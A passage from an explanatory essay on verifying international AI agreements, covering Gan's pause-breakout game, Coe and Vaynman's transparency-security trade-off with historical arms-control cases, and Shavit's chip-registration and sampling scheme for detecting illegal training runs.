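Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. With Gan's payoffs of *T* = 3.2, *C* = 2.5 and *R* = 1.0, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. If the window is 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.0319 findings per month, an average of one every 31 months. This rate deters a violator even though the average wait is more than two and a half times the window, because there is about a one in three chance of a finding within the window.

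If inspectors visited at random times and each visit had a 30% chance of exposing a secret programme, one visit about every nine months would achieve this rate. If the window were six months, they would have to visit twice as often.

The formula works even if some stages of a violation are easier to detect than others, as long as *m* is the average over the window, but it fails if some violators are much better hidden than others. Suppose half of all violators could hide completely and monitors found the rest at twice the normal rate. The average rate would be unchanged, but *p* over 12 months would drop below the threshold, to about 27% instead of 32%. A longer window could never raise it above 50%.

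### What each side will pay

In Gan's game, each country pays for monitoring in advance, whether or not anyone cheats. The cost is ηm, where η is the cost per unit of *m*. A country that refuses to pay ends up in a contested race and gets *R*, so it joins only if C − ηm is at least *R*, which means

m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27, meaning that a detection rate of one finding a month would lower each country's payoff by 27. Restraint raises each country's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, a gain of 1.5, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. With a 12-month window, the rate needed for deterrence lowers each payoff by 0.86, which is less than the gain, so an agreement is still worthwhile.

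Putting the two limits together gives the shortest window that allows an agreement:

w ≥ ηξ/(C − R)

Gan calls this the critical window. In the example it is 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter than this, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than restraint is worth. If it is longer, cooperation is supportable, meaning there is an equilibrium in which both countries pay for monitoring and comply. They could still end up racing, as in the basic game.

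### How a pause shortens the window

*Agreements Have a Clock* describes a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities for 36 months. Both continue their safety research and keep installing chips. Gan assumes that if the follower secretly resumes development, the leader's time to respond ends when the follower catches up.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month and the follower's own research adds a constant *a*, it catches up with a paused leader after

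ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. A follower that lags by six months and gets 80% of its initial progress from diffusion needs 12 months. Doubling its own research cuts this to about 8.2 months, and quadrupling it to about 5.1. The time doesn't halve with each doubling because diffusion is no faster than before.

In the full simulation, the follower's research accelerates as its models improve and its compute grows. Compute doubles every six months. Because additional compute has diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every 12 months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause faces the same gap with more capacity:

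| Month in which the breakout starts | Months to catch up | Findings needed per month | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff of restraint after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country. Restraint becomes worth less than that in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical window of 6.89 months. Monitors could still deter a breakout in month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. By comparison, the pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would last five years.

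The capability gap is the same in month 24 as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would see no reason for concern. A fixed deadline for detection would also be misleading. Suppose the treaty required monitors to detect a breakout within a year, the time the follower would need at the start. If a breakout began in month 12 and monitors found it ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month earlier. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens during the pause, an earlier scheduled restart, or other safeguards. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem in the same way, because the time needed to convert plutonium doesn't shrink each month.

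### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time. The middle column below shows the catch-up time an agreement needs, including any time the leader takes to respond.

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8, where the game's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |
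| Responding takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries match their safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the game stops applying after month 31.8, though deterrence has not failed by then. The pause has 4.2 months left at that point, which is how long the follower would need to catch up. If the follower started a breakout any later, the leader would restart on schedule before being overtaken. If monitoring costs twice as much, deterrence on the first day would cost each country 1.72, which is more than the entire gain from restraint, 1.5.

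The catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause, so each extra month needed to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. A leader that kept staff and chips ready for a restart could therefore make the agreement last much longer, at the risk of alarming its rival.

Matched safety research lowers the deterrence threshold. It also makes restraint worth more, so the countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If it learns at the leader's rate instead, the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a reduction of 32%. Gan applies the same proportional reduction to the 10% risk in the game, which makes the agreement last six and a half months longer. That 10% was chosen by hand, so the extra months only illustrate the size of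 the effect. Checking the safety research would also cost something, but the agreement would still last longer than without matched research unless the cost per unit of monitoring rose by more than 27%.

In Gan's tests, compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the last supportable month most, while the assumed speed of AI progress barely affects it. If AI took 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, the last supportable month would be 19.1.

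Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but negotiators might choose to limit it. The catch-up time falls only because the follower's research capacity grows during the pause. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, and research capacity stayed constant as a result, the window would stop shrinking. This is a reason to limit compute as well as training. Inspectors would then have to check for secretly added chips, which would shorten the window just as declared ones do.

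### Rivals of similar strength

An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower is nearly as strong as the leader. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and no longer relies on diffusion, it needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, because its own research does not slow down near the end as diffusion would. Deterrence then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country will pay for that much at the original cost. At half the cost, an agreement could start, but it would last only about five months according to Gan's formula.

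A larger lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in compute. Without diffusion, cooperation is supportable at the start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half the leader's compute, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter.

If the two countries have equal capability, any secret progress puts the violator ahead immediately, which leaves no time to respond if being ahead is enough to win. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the 18-month transition. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation is never supportable at the original monitoring cost. If the decisive lead is 12 months, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

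The leader can cheat too, and the main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to such a breakout, even though the leader's compute also grows. If Gan lets this response time shrink as well, starting from 12 months, it becomes shorter than the follower's catch-up time and the agreement again ends in month 12.4.

The date also depends on how the countries expect a race to turn out. If they expect the leader to get 55% of the control over the technology instead of half, the follower is harder to deter, and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. If they expect the leader to get only 45%, it rises to 25.7. A leader that publicly claims it would do well in a race may therefore shorten the agreement.

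### How far to trust the date

A breakout has a 68% chance of success at the deterrence threshold. To cut that to 10%, *m* would have to be at least ln(10)/w, which is 0.192 with a 12-month window. At the original cost, each country would have to pay 5.2 for this, more than three times its gain from restraint. The highest *m* that both would pay for on the first day gives a detection probability of 49%. An agreement could therefore deter cheating in Gan's model with a detection probability far below the 90% that American intelligence agencies called "high confidence" in 1979. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets the detection probability for its sampling plans at 90% where a high level is needed and 20% where a low one is. It doesn't derive these levels from a violator's payoffs, and the 2022 edition calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

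Gan has to choose the payoffs to quantify deterrence. If full control of the technology were worth 10 instead of 4 and the other numbers stayed the same, the critical window would be 8.7 months and the agreement would end just before month 12. The payoffs also leave out false alarms. A 10% chance that a false alarm would turn mutual restraint into a contested race would lower the average value of complying from 2.5 to 2.35, which would increase the temptation to cheat and reduce what each country would pay for monitoring. The critical window would rise to about 9.8 months, and the agreement would end around month 8.

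The game also assumes that the follower wins its prize as soon as it overtakes the paused leader, but the simulation of AI progress does not require this. If the follower advances in secret from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. After the leader restarts, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. So if the prize goes to whoever builds such AI first, this breakout fails even without a response. Gan's clock applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack or coerce the leader.

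The game assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe from a mutual pause and 40% from a race. In the simulation that produces the catch-up times, the risk is 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause and 80% for a race from the first day. When a race is that dangerous, the leader's threat to restart is not credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Until then, the two countries would have to maintain the pause without effective deterrence. Under the simulation's risks, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

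A lower risk doesn't necessarily make cooperation easier to sustain. Gan also runs the simulation with a 28% risk from a race. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. Cooperation can be sustained only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan solves a separate game at each review date and assumes in each that restraint, once chosen, lasts until the end of the pause. If both countries expected the agreement to collapse in month 18.9, complying in month 12 would be worth less than 2.5, and the agreement might fail sooner. But Gan points out that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats would also lose the benefits of future cooperation.

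The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's AI system Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the results. Readers can check the formulas for *m* and the critical window by hand, but the catch-up times depend on the simulation. The finding that the window shrinks as compute grows is much better supported than any particular date, because it holds in every variant that has a window.

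The cost of monitoring may be the least realistic number. On the first day, deterrence uses up about a third of what restraint is worth to each country, including its survival. Inspectors' salaries and equipment would hardly cost that much. If η were only 2.7, a tenth of Gan's figure, the critical window would be about three weeks, and the cost of monitoring would not end the agreement before the scheduled restart. But η covers only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm a country might suffer from what inspectors learn about it, which could be much larger.

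## When monitoring threatens the state that is monitored

An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden weapons also sees how the base is laid out, how well its guards work and what else it contains. A rival could use that knowledge in a war or an arms race. A government may therefore refuse inspections that would raise *p*, even if it intends to comply and could easily afford them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this problem the transparency–security trade-off and argues that it is the main obstacle to limiting arms.

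### Opening up or staying closed

In their model, state B may arm and state A may respond. In each round, the two divide disputed issues worth 1 in total:

1. A proposes a division, or ends the game with a costly response such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own.
2. If A has made an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also leads to conflict.
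3. If B has accepted, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. An investment succeeds with a fixed probability, and A then knows at once that B is armed.
4. If the investment has failed, A may still detect it before the next round. Opening up makes this more likely. There are no false alarms.

Opening up may also raise A's payoff from a conflict and lower B's, because A learns where B is weak.

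Without an agreement, B arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in an online appendix that B stays closed to keep A from gaining an advantage in a conflict. B isn't hiding its decision to arm, which A expects anyway. A state with no forbidden weapons could also refuse inspectors to keep a rival from gaining an advantage, so a refusal is weak evidence of a violation.

An agreement saves both states the cost of arming and conflict, so A can afford to offer B better terms in return for restraint. If A catches B cheating, it withdraws them. When A relies only on its own intelligence, such as spies and satellites, a deal is possible if

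δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols are:

- *δ*, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round
- *λ*, the chance that an investment in arms succeeds in one round
- *τ*, the chance that A detects an investment that has failed
- *S*, the surplus, which is the total value that a deal saves for the two states
- *k*, the cost to B of investing for one round
- *W*, B's payoff from the rest of the game once it is armed
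- *V*, B's payoff from the rest of the game if A catches and punishes it

The right side is what B expects to gain by investing for one round. The left side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by investing. B loses the reward if the investment succeeds, which A always notices, or if the investment fails and A detects it.

Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 1, k = 0.05 and W − V = 4. The condition becomes 0.095 + 0.855τ ≥ 0.33, so τ must be at least about 0.275. If the surplus doubles to 2, A can offer a larger reward, and the minimum τ falls to about 0.08.

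These figures look low because *τ* covers a single round, whereas *p* covers the whole violation. B usually has to invest for several rounds, and A may catch it in any of them. A would catch a persistent violator before it was armed about 71% of the time with *τ* at 0.275, and about 42% of the time with *τ* at 0.08.

A state that can arm quickly needs closer monitoring. If λ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the required τ would rise from 0.275 to about 0.68. If a successful violation mattered half as much, so that W − V were 2, a τ of about 0.05 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, which needs less monitoring than a complete ban for the same reason as in Fearon's model.

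### When no level of openness works

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. The first condition still applies, but A can now punish B while holding the inspectors' information, which changes *S* and *V*. A deal with inspections also has to satisfy a second condition:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*X* is A's payoff from a conflict while B is open, and *N* is B's payoff if it closes again and the deal ends before B is armed. The left side adds the value of the current round, what A could get by exploiting the inspectors' information, and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The right side is the total value of all rounds, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. If the left side is above 20, no division gives both states enough to keep the deal.

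Suppose that a conflict is worth 18 to A and 1 to B if B has stayed closed and is not yet armed, and that B's payoff would be 5 once armed. This gives the same *S* and W − V as before. The second condition then holds as long as *X* is no more than about 18.65. Suppose also that A's own intelligence gives a τ of 10%, and that whatever inspections add to A's payoff from a conflict they take from B's. The range of workable inspections depends on how much they reveal:

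| A's gain in a conflict from each extra 10 percentage points of τ | Lowest τ that deters B | Highest τ at which A keeps the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 29.7% | 75.3% |
| 0.2 | 32.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.3 | 36.2% | 31.8% |

In the last row, inspections good enough to deter B reveal so much that A would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. The minimum needed to deter B also rises down the table, because A wants a larger share once it has an advantage, which leaves less to offer B for complying.

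Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections gave A no advantage, some level of openness would always support a deal, however tempted B was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A could respond at least as well as it could have without a deal, and both states would save the cost of arming. In Gan's model, by contrast, a short response window can rule out an agreement because better monitoring uses up resources. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspections as negligible, so in their model only the information that inspections reveal can make monitoring unacceptable.

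The appendix extends the model to two states, each of which can arm itself and monitor the other. A deal is then impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either state. This matters for agreements that treat both sides alike, since inspections that are safe for one state may not be safe for the other.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Saddam Hussein's Iraq had good reason to fear what inspectors might reveal. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension on its own. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and most of its biological programme stayed secret until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore asked to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but also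 housed Saddam. They also had to examine the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and handled his personal security.

Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam's domestic opponents to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

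This account conflicts with the explanation, supported by Baliga and Sjöström's model of ambiguity, that Saddam wanted his enemies to suspect he was armed. Coe and Vaynman reject the usual version, that he wanted to deter Iran, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and a great deal against it. The evidence against it includes recordings of meetings at which Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Saddam may also have wanted to protect his ability to restart the programmes. Coe and Vaynman think safe inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, but that depends on the United States having wanted disarmament more than regime change.

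Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could follow each other's construction through spies and newspapers, without inspections. A factory that made airliners, however, could quickly switch to bombers. Allied supervisors had monitored German forces closely after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. Yet Britain refused permanent inspections of its own forces, because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low and its safety depended on other countries not knowing this.

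The British case goes slightly beyond the model. Ministers worried that France would see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections can therefore weaken a state's alliances as well as help its enemies. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for a rival explanation of the interwar pattern, that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

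Two pairs of Cold War negotiations come closer to an experiment, because in each pair one proposal failed and a similar one later succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept such inspections either. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks later produced SALT I, a 1972 agreement that limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles inside them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. But the 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave it another reason to refuse.

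*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) interprets the same change differently. American satellites had identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the same rockets and launch facilities served both the military and the space programme. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened silos, and the rockets for space launches were larger and visibly different. Satellites and rockets both changed between the two negotiations, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

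The other pair of negotiations concerned intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. Officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America, and the CIA advised dropping inspections altogether. A Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the similar SS-25, which it would allow. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two missiles apart by the size of their second stage, without anyone opening the containers. In 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed detailed inspections at agreed sites.

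Mikhail Gorbachev came to power at the same time, in 1985, and his government concluded that the army resisted inspections mainly to hide its own disorganisation. The sensor may have mattered less than this change of leadership. Negotiating positions are also a poor guide to what governments feared. American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

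Coe and Vaynman point out that the three rivalries account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but not how much states would have saved if inspections had been safe, since some of these governments would have disagreed about limits anyway.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe use two measures to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more about everything else that depends on it.

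They classified 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, and compared the results with the history of negotiations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to monitoring. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | States rely on intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. Examples: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them. Example: production of nuclear material | Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", with almost no agreements. Examples: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

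Nuclear power and nuclear weapons use the same enrichment plants, so satellites alone cannot show what a plant is for. But an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why many states admit the IAEA. The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

Satellites show how a technology can become harder to control. When states signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, spacecraft had few uses and American intelligence expected to recognise one that carried weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed, and during them the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify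 a comprehensive ban, and that disclosing information through inspections might create an unacceptable risk.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone as well. The purpose of an AI system may be visible only in its code, and both armed forces and businesses are likely to use AI for almost everything. An inspector would have to look deep inside a system to learn what it was for, and might learn in the process how to defeat many other systems. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond to a violation only after the harm was done.

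The study's evidence applies less directly to a limit on compute. Its 24 technologies are weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and it deliberately leaves out components such as microprocessors. A compute limit that covered every training run above a certain size would also not require inspectors to tell military from civilian uses. They would need to establish only how large a run was.

Coe and Vaynman similarly note that the great powers of the interwar period could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have made violations much easier to see but harmed their economies far too much. A limit on large training runs would be a milder version of this trade-off. It would be easier to check than a ban on military AI, but it would give up any civilian benefits of larger models. It would still not solve the problem of integration, because the data centres that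 inspectors visited might also do work for the army or the intelligence services.

### Is advanced AI a favourable case?

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but think that a ban on building superintelligence could be one of the easier cases. With current methods, such a project would need the largest data centres, whose construction satellites can detect. The economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded. States could protect most of their secrets by keeping the computers that train frontier models separate from those that run AI for the armed forces. However, the project would become harder to distinguish from other AI work if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

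A 2026 article in War on the Rocks is more doubtful. It considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a threshold. To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, monitors might ask for records of the chips, the connections between them and the traffic over those connections. These records could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

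Better analysis makes this problem worse, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless data. A series of reports stating only that a laboratory had complied could reveal how often it ran experiments. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to estimate when the laboratory's next model would be ready. A state would also have to consider what a rival might later learn by using better AI to analyze the data handed over today. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, improvements in AI would raise both *τ* and *X*, and *X* could keep rising after the inspectors had left.

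The two arguments are partly about different tasks. A satellite may be enough to find a project that needs an enormous new site, and it reveals little that a rival could not already see. Checking that an existing data centre has stayed just below a precise limit requires much more information. The trade-off is therefore mildest when the limit is so high that only a conspicuous project could break it, and it becomes more severe as the limit approaches what companies do every day. Developers also sell their most advanced models as products, and War on the Rocks notes that one cluster may serve commercial, intelligence and military users, so the treaty would probably have to require the separation that Katzke and Futerman rely on.

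Katzke and Futerman also argue that avoiding a race is so valuable that states would accept a relatively high risk of exposing secrets. This corresponds to a larger *S*, which lowered the required τ from 0.275 to 0.08 in the earlier example. But superintelligence could also make a successful violation more valuable. If *S* and W − V both doubled, the required τ would be about 0.30, slightly above the original 0.275. War on the Rocks raises the same concern that a leading state would have little reason to give its rival warning if it expected its lead to bring a lasting monopoly. For states that fear their own superintelligence as much as a rival's, W − V would be small or negative and the problem would largely disappear.

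Some opponents of any agreement think AI cannot be inspected at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that one model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design with no visible change in anything an inspector could count. This is a strong objection to limits on what models do, but a weaker one to limits on chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to control chips through export restrictions, though they show how often smugglers and cloud customers evade the existing ones.

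### Proving compliance without revealing the rest

States might ease the trade-off with methods like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, which measured the feature that separated a banned missile from a permitted one and left the rest of the missile hidden. Such a method moves the two states towards the top row in the table of workable inspections, because it raises τ while revealing little that would help A in a conflict.

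Under managed access, the host and the inspectors agree before a visit on what the inspectors need to see, and the host may cover equipment, switch off screens or restrict the route. At a data centre, inspectors might count chips without seeing what the chips were working on. A host could also use these measures to hide a violation, so the agreement has to give inspectors another way to settle any doubt that a restriction creates.

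With cryptography, a data centre could in principle reveal even less. It could give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of its records, which would not disclose their contents but would no longer match if the operator changed them later. The operator could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that, for example, the recorded runs stayed below the limit, without revealing anything else. The proof would not cover chips left out of the records, so inspectors would still need to know that the records were complete.

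Each side also has to trust the equipment. The inspectors need to know that the host has not tampered with it, and the host needs to know that it collects only what it should. Even the sensor at the missile factory led to an accusation that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. War on the Rocks proposes a standard called filterability, under which the inspected state could check for itself what monitors had collected, kept and passed on. It describes the idea that this standard could be met against a capable state as conjecture.

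States could instead let a third party see everything and report only whether the limit had been kept. Coe and Vaynman note that this would eliminate the trade-off if both sides trusted the monitor to report violations and keep everything else secret. Iraq is also a warning against relying on that trust, because the inspectors whom the CIA reportedly penetrated worked for the United Nations. Even a monitor that kept everything else secret would reveal that a state had complied. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of ambiguity, that disclosure alone could expose an unarmed state to attack.

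## Checking declared data centres and training runs

Cryptography can hide the contents of a data centre's records while showing that they are consistent, but somebody first has to make the records and check that they are true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to do this that later schemes build on. Chips would occasionally record what they were computing, their owners would keep a history of every training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether their records matched the owners' histories. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.

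Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP, and a laboratory wants to train a model on 1,000 H100s for 20 days. At 40% utilisation the run takes about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so it is legal. The laboratory has to convince inspectors that this is the run it did, and that it did not also use its chips for a forbidden one.

### Registering the chips

Inspectors need a list of chips before they can sample from it. In Shavit's scheme, the list starts at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Every chip carries a permanent serial number. Each company that handles a chip is responsible for it until the next company takes over, and the final owner reports any later sale or loss. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. An owner who prefers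 the neutral site can remove the storage drives before sending the servers.

If an owner cannot show inspectors a registered chip, the owner may have sold it secretly or moved it to an undeclared site. The register can therefore reveal diversion, but it does not show what a chip is computing. It also leaves out unregistered chips, including many sold before it began. The more of these there are, the larger the training runs that inspectors cannot rule out.

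In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that governments could set up a register in less than a year. Inspectors could also start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new technology.

### Declaring the run

Which runs a laboratory has to declare depends on the treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's proposal, which has two thresholds:

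- above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it needs approval and monitoring
- below 10^22 FLOP, it needs neither

The example run would need approval. The upper threshold is low compared with the compute used to train recent models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so nobody could legally repeat either run. They chose a cautious threshold because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they would let the parties change it later. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

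The agreement would require any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be monitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size is therefore unlikely to break the ban, though it could easily do training that requires approval.

In Shavit's scheme, the laboratory could commit to its plan before training by giving inspectors a digital fingerprint of its settings, its training data and the order in which it will use that data. Baker and colleagues would eventually require a fuller declaration, including the code, data, trained weights and hardware utilisation, submitted through technology that keeps this information confidential.

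A declaration can expose a plan that openly exceeds the limit. If the declared plan is within the limit, inspectors know at this stage only that the laboratory has asked to do something legal. It could declare a legal run and carry out a different one, or leave a run out of its declaration.

### Records made during the run

A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part of them, and the values change with every step of training. Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, stop the chip at random moments and copy the weights it holds. The laboratory keeps the copy, and the chip either stores a fingerprint of it in memory that only the firmware can alter or sends the fingerprint to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing must be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in different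 weights just before it.

Inspectors examining a chip see its serial number, its stored fingerprints and any signs of tampering. For each fingerprint, the laboratory must produce the matching copy and the history of the run it came from. If the chip took part in an undeclared run, the laboratory will have no honest history to offer.

This evidence has two gaps. First, the same chips can also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell these from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from recording, and the inspectors' conclusions would cover only the rest. Second, a state has unlimited physical access to its own chips and could probably defeat their protections. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage that most such attacks leave behind.

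Separate devices could make records without depending on the chips. A network tap, which samples the data that chips or servers exchange, might show traffic that the declared run would not produce. Power or temperature sensors might show that a supposedly idle rack is busy. These devices monitor the chips only from outside, so inspectors have to infer what the chips are doing. A tap is also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the inspectors don't have the key.

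### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors must examine to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds evidence of an illegal run. One example is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by an owner of 100,000 H100s:

1. An H100 at full speed performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run takes about 115,000 chip-days. To finish in 30 days, the owner needs about 3,820 chips, or 3.8% of the total.
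2. Each chip records its weights once every ten days on average. The chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
3. A chip picked at random therefore holds evidence with a probability of 0.0382 × 0.95, or about 3.63%.
4. If inspectors examine *s* chips, the chance that none of them holds evidence is (1 − 0.0363)^s. This falls to 10% when *s* is about 62.

That is about 760 chips a year. Shavit's table gives 771, which fits a slightly simpler approximation. A real run would not reach full speed, so it would need more chips and be easier to find.

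The number of inspections required grows in proportion to the number of chips and shrinks as the illegal run gets larger. With 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year are enough to detect a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, but detecting a run the size of GPT-3's (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP) takes 24,300.

Shavit also estimates how many inspections would be needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But MIRI's limit is ten times lower, so the same method would take about 2.3 million inspections and 2,300 inspectors. The figure of 10 million chips may also be out of date, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips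 in 2023 alone.

The 90% in this calculation is higher than the detection probability *p* would be. A chip's record proves a violation only if the chip made it after the run had passed the limit, so the calculation applies to runs that continue to twice the limit. The inspectors may find the record as late as 30 days after the run ends, by which time the laboratory could have copied the model elsewhere. To catch a run earlier, they would have to sample continuously and set their target at a fraction of the limit, and halving the target roughly doubles the number of inspections.

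### Checking that the records are true

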